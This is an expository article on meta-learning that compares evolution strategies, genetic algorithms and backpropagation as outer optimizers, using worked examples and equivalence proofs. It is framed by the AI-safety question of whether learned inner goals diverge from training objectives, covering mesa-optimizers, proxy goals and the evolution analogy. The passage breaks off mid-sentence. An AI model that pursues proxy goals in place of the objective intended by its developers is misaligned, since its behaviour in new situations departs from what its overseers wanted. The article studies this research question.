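# Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and backpropagation as outer loops on the same meta-learning tasks

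## Nested learning and the question of where inner goals come from

Meta-learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which one learning process adjusts another. The slow outer loop sets what a learner starts with, and the fast inner loop is the learning it then does on a single task or within a single lifetime. When a lifetime ends, the outer loop scores it, slightly changes what the learner starts with, and runs the learner again. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook, which has to learn the layout of each new kitchen. The outer loop trains the robot across many practice kitchens so that it learns the next one quickly.

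Several kinds of algorithm can serve as the outer loop. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each starting number would affect the final score. An evolution strategy tries random perturbations of one set of numbers and moves the set toward those that scored well. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of distinct candidates and copies the fittest with mutations. Natural selection is the oldest example. It acts on genomes over generations, while individual animals learn within their lifetimes.

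That likeness makes meta-learning relevant to an argument about AI safety. Evolution, the outer loop that produced humans, selected for reproduction, but humans pursue many other goals. Whether we should expect something similar from AI depends partly on whether the type of outer optimizer affects which goals the inner learner pursues.

### One agent, two loops

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives an unusually transparent example. Its agent lives on a six-by-six grid that walls divide into four rooms. One corner holds food and another holds water, and these locations stay fixed within a lifetime but change between lifetimes. The outer objective, the score the outer loop tries to raise, is a measure of fitness equal to the number of time steps on which the agent is not hungry. Eating relieves hunger for a single step. Drinking adds nothing to the score, but a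 thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step, so an agent that stays beside the food soon stops scoring.

The inner loop is Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates, and keeps updating, how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. The agent learns for 75,000 steps and never receives the fitness count. It learns from a reward function that assigns a number to each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. The outer loop tunes these four numbers. A reward function *r* and a randomly drawn environment together produce a life history *h*, and the outer loop looks for the *r* with the highest average fitness *F*(*h*). Singh and colleagues searched by brute force, trying 3,240 reward functions.

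The best reward function penalized the agent 0.05 for each step it spent hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 for each step it spent merely hungry, and rewarded it for being fed. It outperformed the obvious choice, which, like fitness, rewards the agent for not being hungry and treats all other conditions alike. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. Performance peaked when being thirsty as well as hungry added 0.04 to the penalty, and some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents did not eat often enough.

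The reward function encodes the fact that water helps, which is true in every lifetime, but the agent has to learn where the water is because its location changes from one lifetime to the next.

A reward function is only one of the things an outer loop can adjust. The numbers it adjusts, whatever they are, are its outer parameters, and four choices are common:

- The learner's initial weights. A method called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) looks for a starting point from which a few steps of ordinary training are enough for a new task.
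- A reward or loss function, as on the grid.
- The update rule, which may mean a learning rate, the discount on future reward, or the whole formula that turns experience into weight changes.
- The weights of a recurrent network, whose memory carries information from one step to the next. In the method known as RL², these weights stay frozen during a lifetime and all the learning happens in the memory.

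The choice affects how well the learner copes when its environment changes. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) compared learned rewards with MAML and RL² on small grid worlds. RL² did better than the learned reward on the original tasks. They then reversed the agent's controls, so that left meant right and up meant down. New agents learning from the same reward still coped, while MAML and RL² did poorly. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to rewards storing "what" to do and policies storing "how" to do it.

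### Goals and proxies

An inner goal is whatever the inner learner's behavior or learned reward is directed toward, including in situations that did not occur in training. This definition rests on behavior because one based on the model's internal workings is hard to apply. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. They distinguish this objective from the "behavioral objective", which an observer could in principle infer from the model's behavior alone. But they concede that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists, and that the poor interpretability of neural networks would make it difficult to tell whether a given model is one. Behavior can be observed more directly,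 although it does not establish what is happening inside the model.

A proxy is something that correlates with a high outer objective in training but can fail to do so elsewhere. On the grid, relief from thirst is a proxy for fitness. If each drink began to reduce fitness by one point after the outer loop had finished, the agent would keep drinking exactly as before, because it doesn't learn from fitness. A second experiment by Singh and colleagues comes close to showing this directly. Boxes contained food only in the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalized hunger less when a box was half-open, and agents with that reward learned to open boxes during the first 10,000 steps, when no action could raise their fitness. Opening boxes raised their fitness later, when there was food inside.

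Good performance in training cannot reveal whether a learner has the intended goal or a proxy for it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things take the same paths and earn the same score, and only a blue door, or a red object that isn't a door, would separate them. Their formal statement of the problem is short:

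$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the outer parameters, π for the behavior they lead to, and *O* for the outer objective. The learner's own goal affects the expression only through the behavior it produces, so two goals that produce the same behavior in training receive the same score.

More informative training data does not necessarily determine which goal an agent learns, as another of their examples shows. A button always lights a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else lights it, and the score depends on the lamp. The delay lets an observer work out that the score depends on the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp lit both press as often as they can, and the outer loop scores only their behavior.

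When two goals score equally well, something other than the score must determine which one the learner gets. It might be the starting point, a bias toward simple solutions, noise in the search, or the order in which the search finds the candidates. Outer optimizers differ in several of these respects, so the choice of optimizer could affect which of the tied goals the learner gets.

Other proxies don't depend on ties. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a proxy can save the learner from having to make difficult inferences. A child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing a toe without having to reason, as a child who cared only about spreading its genes would, that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. The thirst penalty also spares the learner this kind of reasoning, and it was selected because it scored higher than a reward that tracked fitness faithfully.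 Any outer optimizer able to find the best-scoring reward function on that grid would have selected it, so changing the optimizer should make much less difference to proxies of this kind.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection favors organisms whose genes become more common in later generations. Humans evolved this way but mostly give no thought to gene frequencies. They care about food, company, mates and comfort, and some decide not to have children. The argument from evolution is that since long optimization for one thing produced minds that pursue other things, training an AI on some objective may produce an AI that pursues something else.

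Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* illustrates it with squirrels. Squirrels that felt compelled to hoard nuts survived more winters, without needing to understand why. Evolution could produce that instinct far more easily than it could produce a squirrel that plans its whole life around passing on its genes.

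Not everyone accepts the premise about humans. The essay *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* disputes the usual history, in which evolution made people care about sex, and contraception later broke the link between sex and offspring. Another essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, argues that most people want a future with people like themselves in it, and that this is close to spreading one's genes. A commenter there replied that humans produce babies at a rate far above chance but far below the optimum, and that whether to call this alignment is a matter of interpretation. That seems right, so the human case, though vivid, is a poor way to measure alignment.

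*The Evolution Argument Sucks* rejects nearly every use of the analogy but still grants the weak form of the conclusion, that a process which selects by some criterion can produce things with goals other than meeting it. The grid world demonstrates this with four numbers. The remaining dispute is whether human evolution supports any stronger forecast about AI, given that AI developers mostly use gradient descent.

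Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they base their own argument on properties that many optimizers share. They note that nearly all training methods, including gradient descent and genetic algorithms, are forms of local search. Local search reaches only solutions at the end of a path of more or less steady improvement. A learner that pursues a proxy needs fewer parts than one that also models how the proxy serves the real objective, so they expect local search to find proxy-seeking learners first.

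Where they do distinguish evolution from deep learning, they focus mainly on what each adjusts. A genome specifies a brain only indirectly, through what they call an information funnel, whereas deep learning sets the weights themselves. Early humans also had no sensory evidence that DNA existed, so a brain that cared about its genes would have needed an inborn model of them. Neither point depends on whether the outer loop uses selection or gradients. An outer loop that used gradients to tune a few reward numbers would also have an information funnel.

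In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that human misalignment has causes specific to evolution. He argues mainly against the forecast of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but the mechanism he describes also applies to goals. Evolution is an outer loop around the learning that happens in each brain, and this inner learning takes far more steps. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. Evolution then takes one step and discards what the brain learned, except what culture preserves. In Pope's view, no sensible developer would give an inner learner billions of times more optimization than the outer loop and leave it unsupervised.

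He also argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs" on different data, because a person born today learns from today's environment. On this view, modern humans are not an ancestral system behaving oddly in a new setting. If he is right, contraception does not show how a trained model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

Pope expects that training a language model with the Lion optimizer instead of Adam would have very little effect on how nice the model is, and that the training data matters far more. Both optimizers are gradient methods, so his prediction doesn't cover replacing gradients with evolution.

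On the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* whether gradient descent corresponds better to the learning rule that evolution gave the brain than to evolution itself. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, replied that this was basically correct. In his view, evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm that then runs within a lifetime, by searching over things like brain architecture and reward functions. His longer essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, proposes a different correspondence, in which the genome matches the program code, a human childhood matches the training run, adult thought matches the trained model, and evolution matches the engineers who write the code.

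Byrnes nonetheless considers evolution a fine illustration of one point, that training on a reward need not produce a model whose goal is to maximize that reward. Charlie Steiner, another respondent to the same question, added that if future systems do a lot of meta-learning, evolution might be a better analogy for them than human learning is.

The reply to Pope and Byrnes is that these differences in mechanism don't remove the core problem. Natural selection keeps whatever reproduces, and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes gradient descent as repeatedly amplifying traits that seem to perform. Neither process depends on how the result came about. One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restated the argument without mentioning evolution, arguing that training a system with very many parameters to a low loss doesn't show how it achieves that loss, so you can't infer much about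 its behavior in new conditions without studying it further.

This reply supports the claim that inner goals can depart from the outer objective under either kind of optimizer, but it does not imply that they will depart in the same ways. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in a companion piece, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, that evolution run twice from around the jellyfish stage would almost certainly not give the same results, and that gradient descent without genes would be even less likely to reproduce them.

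### What a swap of optimizers can test

Natural selection and the training of a language model differ in the optimizer, what it adjusts, the number of learning levels, the data and the objective. If humans and language models generalize differently, we can't tell which of these differences is responsible. A matched comparison isolates the effect of the optimizer by changing only the outer optimizer and keeping the tasks, outer parameters, outer objective and inner learner the same. After training, researchers then test the learners in situations where the goal and its proxies call for different behavior.

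If inner goals arise mainly because these optimizers all select for score and are indifferent to the mechanism that produces it, then optimizers that reach the same score should produce much the same mixture of proxies. If the mixtures differ consistently, and by more than repeated runs of a single optimizer do, then lessons from selection would need correcting before they are applied to gradient descent. There is some reason to expect similar mixtures, since selection and gradient descent make the same update on average under certain approximations. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer derives the path of an evolving lineage as a noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness. But the noise is part of what differs between optimizers, and it can determine which proxy a network learns when several score equally well.

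Finding no difference between the outer loops would not refute Pope's argument, because he blames the two-level structure, which both arms of a matched comparison share. Testing his claim would require using the same optimizer in both arms, in one to set a learner's starting conditions and in the other to shape its behavior directly. Byrnes could raise a separate doubt, because he regards most meta-learning research as adjusting a few settings in an algorithm that humans designed. On that view, even a large effect in a grid world would be modest evidence about a process that built the brain from scratch.

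Researchers have already used quite different outer optimizers on the problem Singh and colleagues posed. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, computed the gradient of an agent's fitness with respect to its reward function, and Zheng and colleagues later did something similar at larger scale. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit mutated copies of their parents' reward functions, learn from them during life, and die of hunger or old age. But these studies changed much more than the optimizer. Zheng and colleagues replaced the table of four numbers with a recurrent network that takes the agent's entire history as input, and the 2024 simulation replaced central scoring with selection through births and deaths. The optimizer is therefore only one of several possible reasons for any differences in the resulting rewards.

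## How each outer optimizer computes its update, and when they agree

Take an inner learner with a single weight, *w*. In each lifetime it has to bring *w* close to a target *c*, which is 0 in half of all lifetimes and 4 in the other half. Its loss is (*w* − *c*)²/2. The learner starts from an initial weight φ, the only outer parameter, and takes one step of gradient descent of size 0.5. The slope of its loss at φ is φ − *c*, so the step leads to

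$$w' = \phi - 0.5(\phi - c) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\phi + c)$$

which is halfway between the start and the target. The remaining loss is (φ − *c*)²/8, and its average over the two tasks is

$$J(\phi) = \frac{\phi^2}{8} - \frac{\phi}{2} + 1$$

The outer loop minimizes *J*, or equivalently maximizes the outer objective −*J*. At φ = 0 the average loss is 1. The best starting point is φ = 2, midway between the targets, where the average loss is 0.5. An outer optimizer starting from 0 should therefore increase φ. The optimizers differ in how they compute this direction and how far they move φ.

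### The meta-gradient

Backpropagation finds the slope of *J* with the chain rule. The final loss depends on *w′*, and *w′* depends on φ:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi} = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\,L_c'(w')\,\bigl(1 - \alpha L_c''(\phi)\bigr)\right]$$

Here *L* is the learner's loss and α is the inner step size. The factor in round brackets measures how much the final weight moves when the initial weight moves. It contains a second derivative because the inner step uses the slope at φ, which changes with φ.

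In the example, the second derivative is 1, so the factor is 0.5. When *c* is 0, the learner starts at its target and contributes 0 to the gradient. When *c* is 4, it ends at 2, where the slope is −2, so it contributes 0.5 × (−2) = −1. The average is −0.5, so with an outer learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent moves φ from 0 to 0.1.

Second derivatives take a lot of computation in large networks, so some methods drop them. In the example this would give −1, which has the right sign but is twice the right size. In other cases, dropping them gives the wrong sign. Suppose the loss curved three times as sharply, and consider only the target at 4. From φ = 0, the inner step would overshoot to 6, where the slope is +6. Without the second derivative, the outer loop would lower φ, away from the target. The full formula multiplies +6 by 1 − 1.5, which gives −3, so the outer loop correctly raises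 φ.

With many weights the second derivative becomes a matrix *H*, the Hessian, and each of *K* inner steps contributes a factor:

$$\frac{\partial w_K}{\partial \phi} = (I - \alpha H_{K-1})\cdots(I - \alpha H_0)$$

A long product like this tends to vanish or explode. In the example, twenty inner steps would shrink the influence of φ to about a millionth. Backpropagation also has to store or recompute the learner's state at every inner step, so its memory use grows with the learner's lifetime. For both reasons, researchers often backpropagate over only a short window.

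Reinforcement learning is more complicated because φ also influences which actions the agent tries and therefore what data it learns from. In Beck and colleagues' general objective, a lifetime may begin with free exploration episodes whose returns don't count. Those episodes matter only through what the agent learns from them, and the meta-gradient has to capture that effect. The chain rule can't pass through an environment that the optimizer can't differentiate, so the usual remedy is a policy gradient. The agent chooses its actions at random, and the optimizer raises the probability of actions that preceded high returns. This gives an estimate of the slope that has its own sampling noise, so a comparison of outer optimizers in reinforcement learning often compares one noisy estimate with another.

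### The evolution strategy

An evolution strategy needs no derivative of *J*, only the scores of lifetimes that start from φ plus Gaussian noise. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, derive the update from a blurred objective, which is the average of *J* over a Gaussian cloud centred on φ:

$$J_\sigma(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[J(\phi + \sigma\epsilon)\right] = \int J(x)\,p(x;\phi,\sigma)\,dx$$

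The noise ε has a standard deviation of 1, and the perturbation scale σ stretches it. In the integral, φ appears only in the Gaussian density *p*, so *J* itself can have jumps and flat steps. Differentiating the density with respect to its centre multiplies it by (*x* − φ)/σ², which is the same as ε/σ. This gives

$$\nabla J_\sigma(\phi) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\epsilon\,J(\phi+\sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

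The strategy estimates this average from a finite number of perturbations, weighting each by its score.

Single samples can be very poor. Take φ = 0, σ = 0.1 and ε = 1. The loss at 0.1 is 0.95125, and the formula gives about +9.5. With ε = −1 the loss is 1.05125 and the formula gives about −10.5. Both are far from −0.5 because a loss of about 1, common to the two samples, swamps the small difference between them. Salimans and colleagues therefore evaluate perturbations in mirrored pairs, a technique known as antithetic sampling:

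$$\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\left[J(\phi+\sigma\epsilon) - J(\phi-\sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

The common part now cancels. The pair at 0.1 and −0.1 gives (0.95125 − 1.05125)/0.2 = −0.5, which matches the meta-gradient. In general, a draw of ε gives −ε²/2, which averages −0.5. This paired estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.7, compared with about 7 for the average of two independent samples, which takes the same amount of compute.

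The two slopes agree at every σ here because *J* is quadratic, and blurring a quadratic only adds a constant. They can differ if *J* has a cubic term. For example, adding 0.1φ³ to *J* leaves the true slope at 0 unchanged but raises the average ES estimate there by 0.3σ². The increase is 0.003 when σ is 0.1, but it is 0.3 when σ is 1, which changes the estimated slope from −0.5 to −0.2.

In large networks such errors can add up, because a perturbation of *d* parameters has a length of about σ√*d*. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the average ES update converges to the ordinary gradient as *d* grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. If σ shrinks at exactly that rate, the update can retain third-derivative terms. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can diverge even on well-behaved cubic functions. Their proof assumes that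 the objective is smooth near the current parameters (it may have jumps further away), that it grows no faster than a polynomial, and that its gradient's length doesn't grow with *d*.

Many implementations also replace raw scores with ranks. Salimans and colleagues did so to limit the influence of outliers and to make the search less likely to get stuck in local optima early on. Ranking discards some information about the slope. If the better member of a pair is always assigned 0.5 and the worse one −0.5, the pair at 0.1 and −0.1 produces the same update whether *J* is steep or nearly flat.

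Standardizing the scores, by subtracting the population's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation, has a similar effect. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) show in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that after this standardization, the step's length depends almost entirely on the step-size setting, the number of parameters and the population size, while the scores determine its direction. A practical ES can therefore move in the same direction as gradient descent, on average, but by a different distance.

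### The genetic algorithm

In each generation, a genetic algorithm selects the best candidates as parents and mutates copies of them. Some versions also recombine, building a child from parts of two parents. Many keep the best candidate unchanged, so that it isn't lost if all the mutated copies are worse.

Start again from φ = 0, with one child at −0.1 and another at 0.1. Their losses are 1.05125 and 0.95125, and the algorithm keeps the child at 0.1. This happens to be where gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 landed, but the agreement doesn't last:

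| Current φ | Slope of *J* | Gradient step | Average paired ES step | GA step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.1 |
| 1.9 | −0.025 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.1 |

The size of the GA's step depends on the size of the mutation, and the slope only determines which child is selected. With these settings, the GA reaches the best value, 2, in twenty generations, when gradient descent has reached only about 1.28. Both of the next children are worse than their parent, so the GA stays at 2 if the parent can survive and otherwise moves away.

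Recombination needs at least two outer parameters, so in this example the outer loop also tunes the inner step size. One parent has a starting weight of φ = 2 and an inner step size of 0.1, for an average loss of 1.62. The other has φ = 0 and a step size of 0.5, for an average loss of 1. A child with the first parent's starting weight and the second's step size has a loss of 0.5, lower than either parent's. The opposite combination has a loss of 3.24. Recombination helps here because a good starting weight lowers the loss whatever the step size. In a neural network, the value of one weight usually depends on many others, so mixing two good networks can easily produce a bad one.

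Selecting winners and averaging over perturbations can also lead to quite different behavior. Suppose the learner has a thousand more weights that are already at their best values, and each adds *x*²/2 to the loss when it moves a distance *x*. Mutating them all with σ = 0.1 adds about 5 to the loss, so the mirrored children now have losses of about 5.95 and 6.05, while their parent's loss is still 1. A GA that lets the parent compete would reject both children. An ES would still estimate the slope along φ as −0.5 from the difference of 0.1 between the children's losses.

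Dailey and colleagues used an ES with thirty perturbations per step to train a seven-billion-parameter language model on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through the run, the share of perturbed models that beat their parent fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving. Random perturbations in so many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so the general curvature of the landscape lowers their scores by roughly the same amount. The remaining differences in score still carry information about which directions are good.

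### Noise, memory and cost

The drawback of the ES is that it also moves the weights that don't matter. In the example with a thousand extra weights, one mirrored pair produces a typical estimate of 0.5 along φ and a random vector about 16 long across the rest. Averaging over 10,000 pairs keeps the 0.5 and reduces the random part to about 0.16. For standardized scores on a straight slope, Dailey and colleagues give the general relation:

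$$\text{signal} = \alpha, \qquad \text{noise} = \alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

In this formula α is the outer step size and *N* is the number of perturbations. With seven billion parameters and thirty perturbations, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit along the gradient. It still improves, which shows that most directions have little effect on a pretrained model's performance.

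Smaller networks show the same pattern in a milder form. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) compared ES updates with true gradients on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 3.9% that stayed stable during training. The paper hypothesized that for small σ, an ES of any population size performs like stochastic gradient descent with a suitable amount of independent noise added.

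More perturbations reduce sampling noise but not the systematic error from blurring the objective. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) separates the two in a convergence bound for smooth losses. One term of the bound falls as training goes on and another falls as the population grows, but a third, the squared difference between the average update and the true gradient, remains. A larger population therefore brings the ES update closer to the gradient of the blurred objective, which is close to the true gradient only if σ is small enough.

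The ES has an advantage when lifetimes are long. Salimans and colleagues point out that the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions, because each action adds its own randomness. An ES draws its noise once, at the start, so the variance of its estimate doesn't grow this way. Discounting later rewards reduces the variance of policy gradients but biases them when actions have lasting effects.

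The ES also needs less memory, since it keeps only a final score for each lifetime. Salimans and colleagues estimated that dropping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation per episode and may save an even larger share of the memory. If parallel machines share their random seeds, each can reconstruct the others' perturbations, so they need to exchange only single numbers. But on most Atari games, their ES needed three to ten times as much data as a standard policy-gradient method to match that method's final performance.

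The savings are also not automatic on modern hardware, because graphics processors are efficient when they use the same weights for many inputs, and an ordinary ES gives every member of the population different weights. Sarkar and colleagues built perturbations from products of thin matrices, which let the members share most of the calculation, and trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than with an ordinary ES. In meta-learning, each evaluation is a complete run of the inner learner, so the amount of computation grows with the population size times the length of a run.

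A GA has the same memory advantage within a lifetime but has to keep several candidates between generations. It also uses less of the information in its scores. Identifying the best of thirty candidates gives at most about 5 bits, whereas a full ranking can give about 108. Dailey and colleagues tested the effect of this by moving the parent toward the best of thirty perturbations, with the step scaled to the length of a normal ES update. The model improved, but significantly less than with the averaged update.

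### Three equivalence results

Despite these differences, several proofs show that evolution by mutation and selection is equivalent to gradient descent in certain limits. Each proof uses a different definition of evolution.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyze a procedure with no population. A single network receives a Gaussian mutation of scale σ in all its weights. It keeps the mutation if the loss *U* does not rise. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, it keeps the mutation with probability exp(−βΔ*U*), so a large β makes the procedure strict. For small mutations the weights *x* then follow

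$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\nabla U(x) + \text{noise}$$

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2 and random jitter. If the procedure never accepts a rise in loss, β is infinite and the equation changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla U(x)}{|\nabla U(x)|} + \text{noise}$$

Dividing the gradient by its length leaves only its direction. On the one-weight example with σ = 0.1, the strict procedure moves φ by about 0.04 per step on average, however steep the slope is. With β = 2, the average movement at φ = 0 is 0.005 and halves when the slope halves, but each step also varies randomly by about 0.1.

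The reason is that a mutation and its mirror image are equally likely, but the one that lowers the loss is more likely to survive. Movement across the slope cancels out on average, leaving movement down it. The proof holds for any network architecture, but it requires the loss to be a fixed function of the weights and the mutations to be small enough that the loss is approximately linear over their length. With finite β, the change in βU at each mutation must also be small.

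Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. They averaged 100 independent runs of a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, and the average was essentially the network that gradient descent produced. In another test, with β = 1,000, individual runs bore little resemblance to the gradient-descent path, although their average followed it approximately. Shrinking the mutations makes the jitter fade only in the strict version. At finite β, smaller mutations slow the descent and the jitter in the same proportion, and in the long run the procedure still visits solutions with probability proportional to exp(−β*U*), so they would not have brought those runs together.

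Whitelam and colleagues conclude that where the correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same networks, which therefore generalize in the same way. This goes too far for inner goals, because the average over evolutionary runs can match gradient descent even when no individual run does. For example, a loss might have equally deep valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. Gradient descent that starts exactly on the ridge stays there. Evolution ends up in each valley half the time, so its average over runs is also 0. If the valleys stood for two proxies that score equally well in training, every evolved learner would have one proxy or the other as its goal, and we couldn't tell which from the average.

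The second result uses a population. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023), start from a genetic model in which selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each mutation either spreads through the population or dies out before another interferes. They define a class of algorithms that test random perturbations one at a time, never combine the results, and greedily keep the best perturbation. They prove that as the number of perturbations goes to infinity, the best one converges to the gradient step. The proof assumes a locally smooth loss, a nonzero gradient and a step size that approaches zero.

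Among all points within a short distance of the parent, the best one lies in the direction of steepest improvement, and a large enough sample will include a point close to it. The definition covers GAs that rely on mutation alone, but not ES, which averages over many evaluations, or GAs with recombination, which mix parents.

An infinite sample is also a very strong requirement, because random sampling has no realistic chance of coming within 30 degrees of the gradient in more than about 100 dimensions, as Kucharavy and colleagues acknowledge. By their formula, the chance is less than one in 10³⁰ for 100 dimensions. Even so, with only twenty samples per step, an algorithm from their class trained a network of 9,854 parameters to over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits in 800 steps. Their explanation is plausible but separate from the theorem. They argue that ordinary training is noisy, with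 gradients from different small batches of data often nearly at right angles, so many directions are good enough.

They also found that perturbations which lowered the loss were about as close to perpendicular as random vectors are, and inferred that averaging them is probably undesirable. That doesn't follow, because in thousands of dimensions, vectors that share a small helpful component still look perpendicular, and averaging preserves that component while the rest cancels. The test by Dailey and colleagues, in which the average beat the best of thirty, also suggests that averaging can help, at least for pretrained language models.

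A third argument models natural selection more directly. In its simplest form, a parent divides into a perfect clone and a mutant, and one of them, more likely the fitter, becomes the ancestor of all later generations. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and fitness is a fixed function of a continuous genome, the average step points exactly up the fitness gradient, again by symmetry.

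This argument extends to larger populations in two cases. If each mutation either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears, the probability of takeover replaces the probability of winning. If many mutations circulate at once, recombination can restore the equivalence by letting each mutation spread or die out based on its own effect, provided that the whole population eventually mixes and that mutations are too small to affect one another's chances of spreading. The total change is then a sum of steps that each point up the gradient on average.

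### What the equivalence is worth

Critics of these models of natural selection accept that they behave somewhat like gradient descent with noise, but deny that this amounts to an equivalence. In biology, selection means leaving more or fewer descendants than average, which has no close counterpart in a model where only one lineage survives. The model's step size also depends on the slope differently than it does in gradient descent. And a real population on a neural network's loss landscape would probably split into several groups at the first saddle point, where the loss decreases in more than one direction.

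Their most specific complaint is about the noise. Stochastic gradient descent is noisy because each batch is a different sample of the data. Suppose the average gradient for two weights is zero, but every training example pushes them both up or both down. Gradient descent will then move them together at random. In the selection model, mutations of the two weights are independent and have no effect on fitness, so the weights drift separately.

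Critics also raise the difference between levels that Pope and Byrnes emphasize, which no theorem about a single level of optimization can settle.

Defenders of the models reply that the caveats were stated from the start, and that the two processes still have more in common than being local searches that involve chance, because the steps point systematically up the fitness gradient. They add that popular optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp also rescale their steps, and that hardly anyone expects the choice among these optimizers to affect conclusions about goals. They concede that they have not shown the noise to be equivalent, and that the models omit speciation, fitness that depends on the rest of the population, learning within a lifetime, and culture.

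The reply adequately supports the modest claim that neither process guarantees a learner whose goal is the score itself. It is weaker on which proxy a learner acquires, because the noise that the defenders treat as a detail may decide between goals that score equally well. Gradient descent drifts mainly along directions in which the gradients from different training examples differ, whereas drift in the simple selection model has no preferred direction. We would need experiments to find out whether this leads to different goals in practice.

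Some evolutionary theorists think the equivalence needs different foundations. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, accepts the mathematics of Whitelam and colleagues but considers it useless to biologists, because it borrows its temperature and its noise from physics. He starts from the Price equation, a standard identity in population genetics, which gives the change in a population's average genome as

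$$\Delta\bar{\phi} = V f$$

where *V* is the population's variance and *f* is the slope of relative fitness against the genome. For a population with little variance, *f* is close to the gradient of log fitness. In the one-weight example, let fitness be exp(−*J*) and let the population have a standard deviation of 0.1 around φ = 0. The average then moves by about 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005 per generation.

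With several parameters, *V* is a matrix and can change the direction of the update. If a population has four times the variance in one trait as in another, equal slopes move the first trait four times as far. Engineers call such a matrix a preconditioner, and several advanced optimizers work by choosing a good one. Grimmer proves that many gradient methods become faithful simulations of evolution once they include noise of a particular form, which depends on the mutation rate and on how the variance changes. Adam qualifies only after a change to its momentum term. The proof assumes that reproduction is asexual and that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common its type is.

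### Outside the limit

The assumptions of these proofs exclude much of what makes evolution distinctive, including large mutations. A large mutation can jump from one valley to another across a ridge that a small step can't cross. Whitelam and colleagues note that evolution with larger mutations no longer follows gradient descent but can still learn, until the mutations become too large for it to learn in a reasonable time. An ES with a large σ also departs from the local slope, because it follows an average over a wide neighborhood.

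A second omission is persistent diversity. Gradient descent and an ES each carry forward a single set of outer parameters, whereas a GA can keep several lineages in different valleys. In the maze where every door is red, a population could contain both door-seekers and red-seekers for as long as they scored equally well. When fitness depends on what the rest of the population is doing, selection can even preserve a mixture indefinitely, as it does with males and females. The fitness landscape then changes with the population, so there is no fixed gradient to follow.

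With recombination, the equivalence holds only when mutations are tiny and the population mixes freely. Otherwise, recombination can combine two distant candidates in a single jump, as in the example with the inner step size, or break up a set of genes that work well only together. Grimmer assumes asexual reproduction, which rules out both.

Finally, mutations can be more likely in some directions than in others. DNA changes in discrete ways, some much more common than others, and engineers sometimes design mutation operators that favor particular changes. The symmetry argument then fails, and the average step no longer points along the gradient. This could matter most when two goals score equally, because a bias in mutation can then push a population steadily toward one of them.

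## How much of a lifetime the outer loop sees

The equivalence results assume that both optimizers maximize the same score, but in meta-learning experiments they often don't. An outer loop that uses backpropagation usually covers only a short window of each lifetime, a shortcut called truncation, whereas an evolution strategy can score the whole lifetime.

Suppose an outer loop can give a learner one of two drives. Drive A earns 1 point per step from the start. Drive B earns nothing for 10 steps, while the agent prepares, and then 3 points per step. Over a window of *K* steps the totals are

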